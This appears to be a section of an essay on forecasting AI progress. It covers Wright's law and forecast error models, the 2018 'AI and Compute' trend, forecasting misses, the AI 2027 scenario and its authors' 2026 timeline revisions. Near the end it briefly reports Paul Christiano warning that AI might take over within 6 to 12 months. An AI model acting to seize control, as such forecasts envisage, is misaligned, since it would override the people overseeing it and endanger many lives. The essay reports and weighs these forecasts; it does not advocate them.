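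Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was almost as good. The two were hard to tell apart because production had usually grown exponentially too. If production growth slowed, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall more slowly, while Moore's law would not. Forecasters of AI have the same problem, since compute, spending and research staff have all risen together for years.

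Nagy and his colleagues found that forecast errors grew in a fairly regular way with the number of years ahead. When the error was measured on a logarithmic scale, its square root grew linearly, so the error itself grew faster than linearly.

Doyne Farmer, one of Nagy's co-authors, and François Lafond worked out how large the errors should be in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, and checked the theory against past data on 53 technologies. In the simplest version of their model,

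typical error = σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

σ is the typical size of the random shock each year, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of data. The τ term comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from having misjudged the trend itself. The next table shows the typical factor by which a forecast misses if σ is 0.2, or roughly 20 per cent a year.

| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 20 years of data |
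|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 3.5 |

The faster trend in AI capability began in 2024, so forecasters have about two and a half years of data on it. By this formula, a five-year forecast from that record is as uncertain as a ten-year forecast from 20 years of data.

These results are encouraging for forecasts of the price of computation a few years ahead, but less so for forecasts of intelligence, because capability, unlike cost, has no natural unit. The model also assumes that the underlying trend stays the same. In addition, Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that had not clearly improved, and a forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out.

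### The compute trend that broke

*AI and Compute*, published in May 2018 by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems. It found that the compute used in the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or increasing about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI's Greg Brockman used the trend to argue that near-term AGI was plausible.

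The largest system in the study was AlphaGo Zero, trained in 2017 with roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The table extends the trend from there to three later models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute on the 2018 trend | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^26 | about 400-fold |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^29 | about 6,000-fold |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^31 | about 70,000-fold |

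In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues analysed 123 systems and found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. OpenAI's trend line was steeper partly because its small sample included AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large run for its time. The trend was also hard to sustain because chips were getting cheaper far more slowly than compute was growing, so developers had to spend several times more on each year's largest run.

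Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, warned against reading the trend as a sign that AGI was near. He argued that if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had also overestimated how much progress each increase produced and how long the growth could last. Both mistakes would be reasons to expect a slowdown. He pointed out that people usually draw this conclusion in other fields. Drug companies, for example, worry that new drugs arrive at a steady rate even though research spending is rising exponentially.

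Garfinkel allowed one exception. If AI needs a certain amount of compute to match people, faster growth in compute means developers will reach that amount sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. But someone who argues this way has to estimate the threshold independently, show that developers will reach it before growth stops, and show that compute is nearly all they need. He doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for all three.

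He was right that the growth could not last, but AI progress did not slow down. GPT-3 used only slightly more compute than AlphaGo Zero but could attempt a huge range of language tasks, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. Developers had found a much more useful way to use their compute, and better algorithms let them get more capability from the same amount. Progress on both main measures of capability sped up in 2024. METR found that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

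Compute growth slowed from about 11.5-fold a year, on OpenAI's estimate, to about fourfold, which is still very fast, so the slowdown only partly tests his argument. Forecasters will get a better test if spending levels off around 2030.

### Misses in both directions

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected 13 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by June 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50 per cent in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast.

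The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that included superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

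Forecasts about jobs, by contrast, have tended to predict automation too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals in the United States were still short of radiologists in 2025. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and benchmarks likewise cover only part of most jobs.

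Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research progress appeared earlier, has been wrong in both directions in two years. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a METR time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5's was about 3 hours. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up, but not by much. According to thezvi, he expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

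A forecaster with the right overall trend could still be much too cautious about one type of task and too optimistic about another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, compared with an earlier expectation of about 4 times. For randomly chosen work inside AI companies, it estimates a time horizon two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

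Predicted dates for AGI have also moved both earlier and later. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, the forecast time until AGI fell from about 50 years in 2020 to about five years in early 2025. The median date for its stricter AGI question was about 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026, so the expected wait barely shortened over those 19 months.

AI researchers' forecasts have also shifted a lot. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But wording the same question differently can change the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as that shift. A survey can produce a precise median even when most respondents have no firm view.

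### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project. His 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted the next few years of AI unusually well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some errors, such as a wave of AI propaganda that never came, but says he got most of it right. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, helped write *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge.

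In the new scenario, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially. They pass human level in the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. Eli Lifland, another author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028. The group also accepted that so much detail made the exact story less likely to come true.

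The forecasters later graded their scenario and found that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted. An essay on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up of AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. Revenue was at 80 per cent of the predicted level, and one of the forecasters replied that it had since passed the prediction.

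Kokotajlo moved his dates back. The Irish Examiner reported the change under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and quoted an expert who thought people were beginning to notice the "enormous inertia in the real world". Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder then moved earlier, from late 2029 around the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

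The group also changed what it extrapolated. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that perhaps no finite time horizon would be long enough for an Automated Coder. Forecasters also disagreed about whether doublings of the horizon should keep getting easier, which greatly changes the dates. The group's new preferred method used coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they measured how quickly "uplift minus 1" doubles, with an uplift of 2 becoming 3, then 5, then 9. Uplift is closer to what the forecast is about, but the measurements are poor because programmers are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

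### The revisions of November 2026

After METR published its findings on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress there 1.7 times as fast, since AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. This put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

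Kokotajlo and Lifland's group now forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Such a system would be so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that an AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

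They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| What they extrapolated | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing what to try), at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| How much each extra ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work | Mid-2028 |
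| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the methods behind these dates depend on what happened in the same year at one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several of the dates would move later.

The last row needs particular caution because the group kept only the runs that match METR's estimate. This assumes that the model is sound and that reality happened to follow one of its rare fast paths. The model might instead be wrong, or METR's estimate might be too high. When the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. The group looked for reasons why the model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

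In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a 15 per cent chance by 2030, and a 40 per cent chance by 2040, of an AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star that captures its energy. His warning in November 2026 was much more urgent. Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He made his case in three Hinton lectures, mentioned in thezvi's *AI #196*, and in another interview with Patel, where he said that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months.

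Christiano's two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because building a Dyson sphere requires extraordinary technology, while a much weaker AI could cause a disaster. Also, "a reasonable chance" doesn't give a specific probability. Mother Jones calls his timing an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away.

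Others revised their forecasts less. Thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He argues that people who changed their minds dramatically because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing much the same acceleration.

### Reasons to expect later dates

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence covers only AI research. The AI Futures Project treats the step from superhuman research to superhuman performance at nearly everything as one more research problem. People who expect this step to take longer think the hard part is collecting data in other fields, and METR's report has no evidence about that.

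He also doubts the staff estimates of how much AI helps. In an earlier essay, he had used a sevenfold gain in labour to explain most of Anthropic's acceleration. He now thinks this implies absurd choices. In Greenblatt's formula, seven times the labour multiplies progress by

7^0.55 ≈ 2.9

To cancel that gain, a company would have to lose 91 per cent of its compute for experiments. It should therefore be willing to give up almost that much to keep its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute, which by the same formula corresponds to only about 1.3 times the labour.

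This check probably underestimates the total gain, because OpenAI's researchers were choosing between the newest AI and GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than between AI and no AI. They also work for a different company. Tadepalli also thinks the true gain is higher than 1.3, but not by much.

His other evidence is that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals in public models, even though he believes its internal models were weaker. If better internal AI were now the main source of progress, the leaders should have pulled away. But DeepMind may still be behind internally, and a company can catch up by copying methods that others have found.

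Naam thinks the records of real work at OpenAI and Google undermine the short forecasts, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. That comparison is a good reason to expect slow effects on society, but it's a weaker guide to how soon a laboratory could build a superhuman system. The survey median of 2047 reflects what researchers thought in 2023, before reasoning models and coding agents.

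### How one speed-up gives many dates

Todd estimated earlier in 2026 that the existing trend would lead to something like AGI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, and that an acceleration could cut this to one or two. Even people who accept METR's factor of two can disagree about timing by much more than that, because they also have to estimate how far away the target is and how the speed-up will change.

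Suppose progress has just reached twice its old pace. The table shows how long it would take to reach targets that were four and ten years away at the old pace.

| What happens to the pace | Target 4 years away at the old pace | Target 10 years away at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Stays doubled for a year, then returns to the old pace | 3 years | 9 years |
| Stays doubled | 2 years | 5 years |
| Keeps accelerating, doubling again every year | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |

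The AI Futures Project thinks the target is close and the pace will keep rising, which puts it near the bottom left of the table. Someone who attributes much of the speed-up to extra compute, and thinks AI still lacks skills that present training can't easily provide, belongs nearer the top right. More measurements at Anthropic will help to show whether the pace is still rising. They will be much less help in estimating the distance to the target, because nobody has measured how much research taste an AI needs before people become unnecessary, or how much skill it needs in fields where answers are hard to check.
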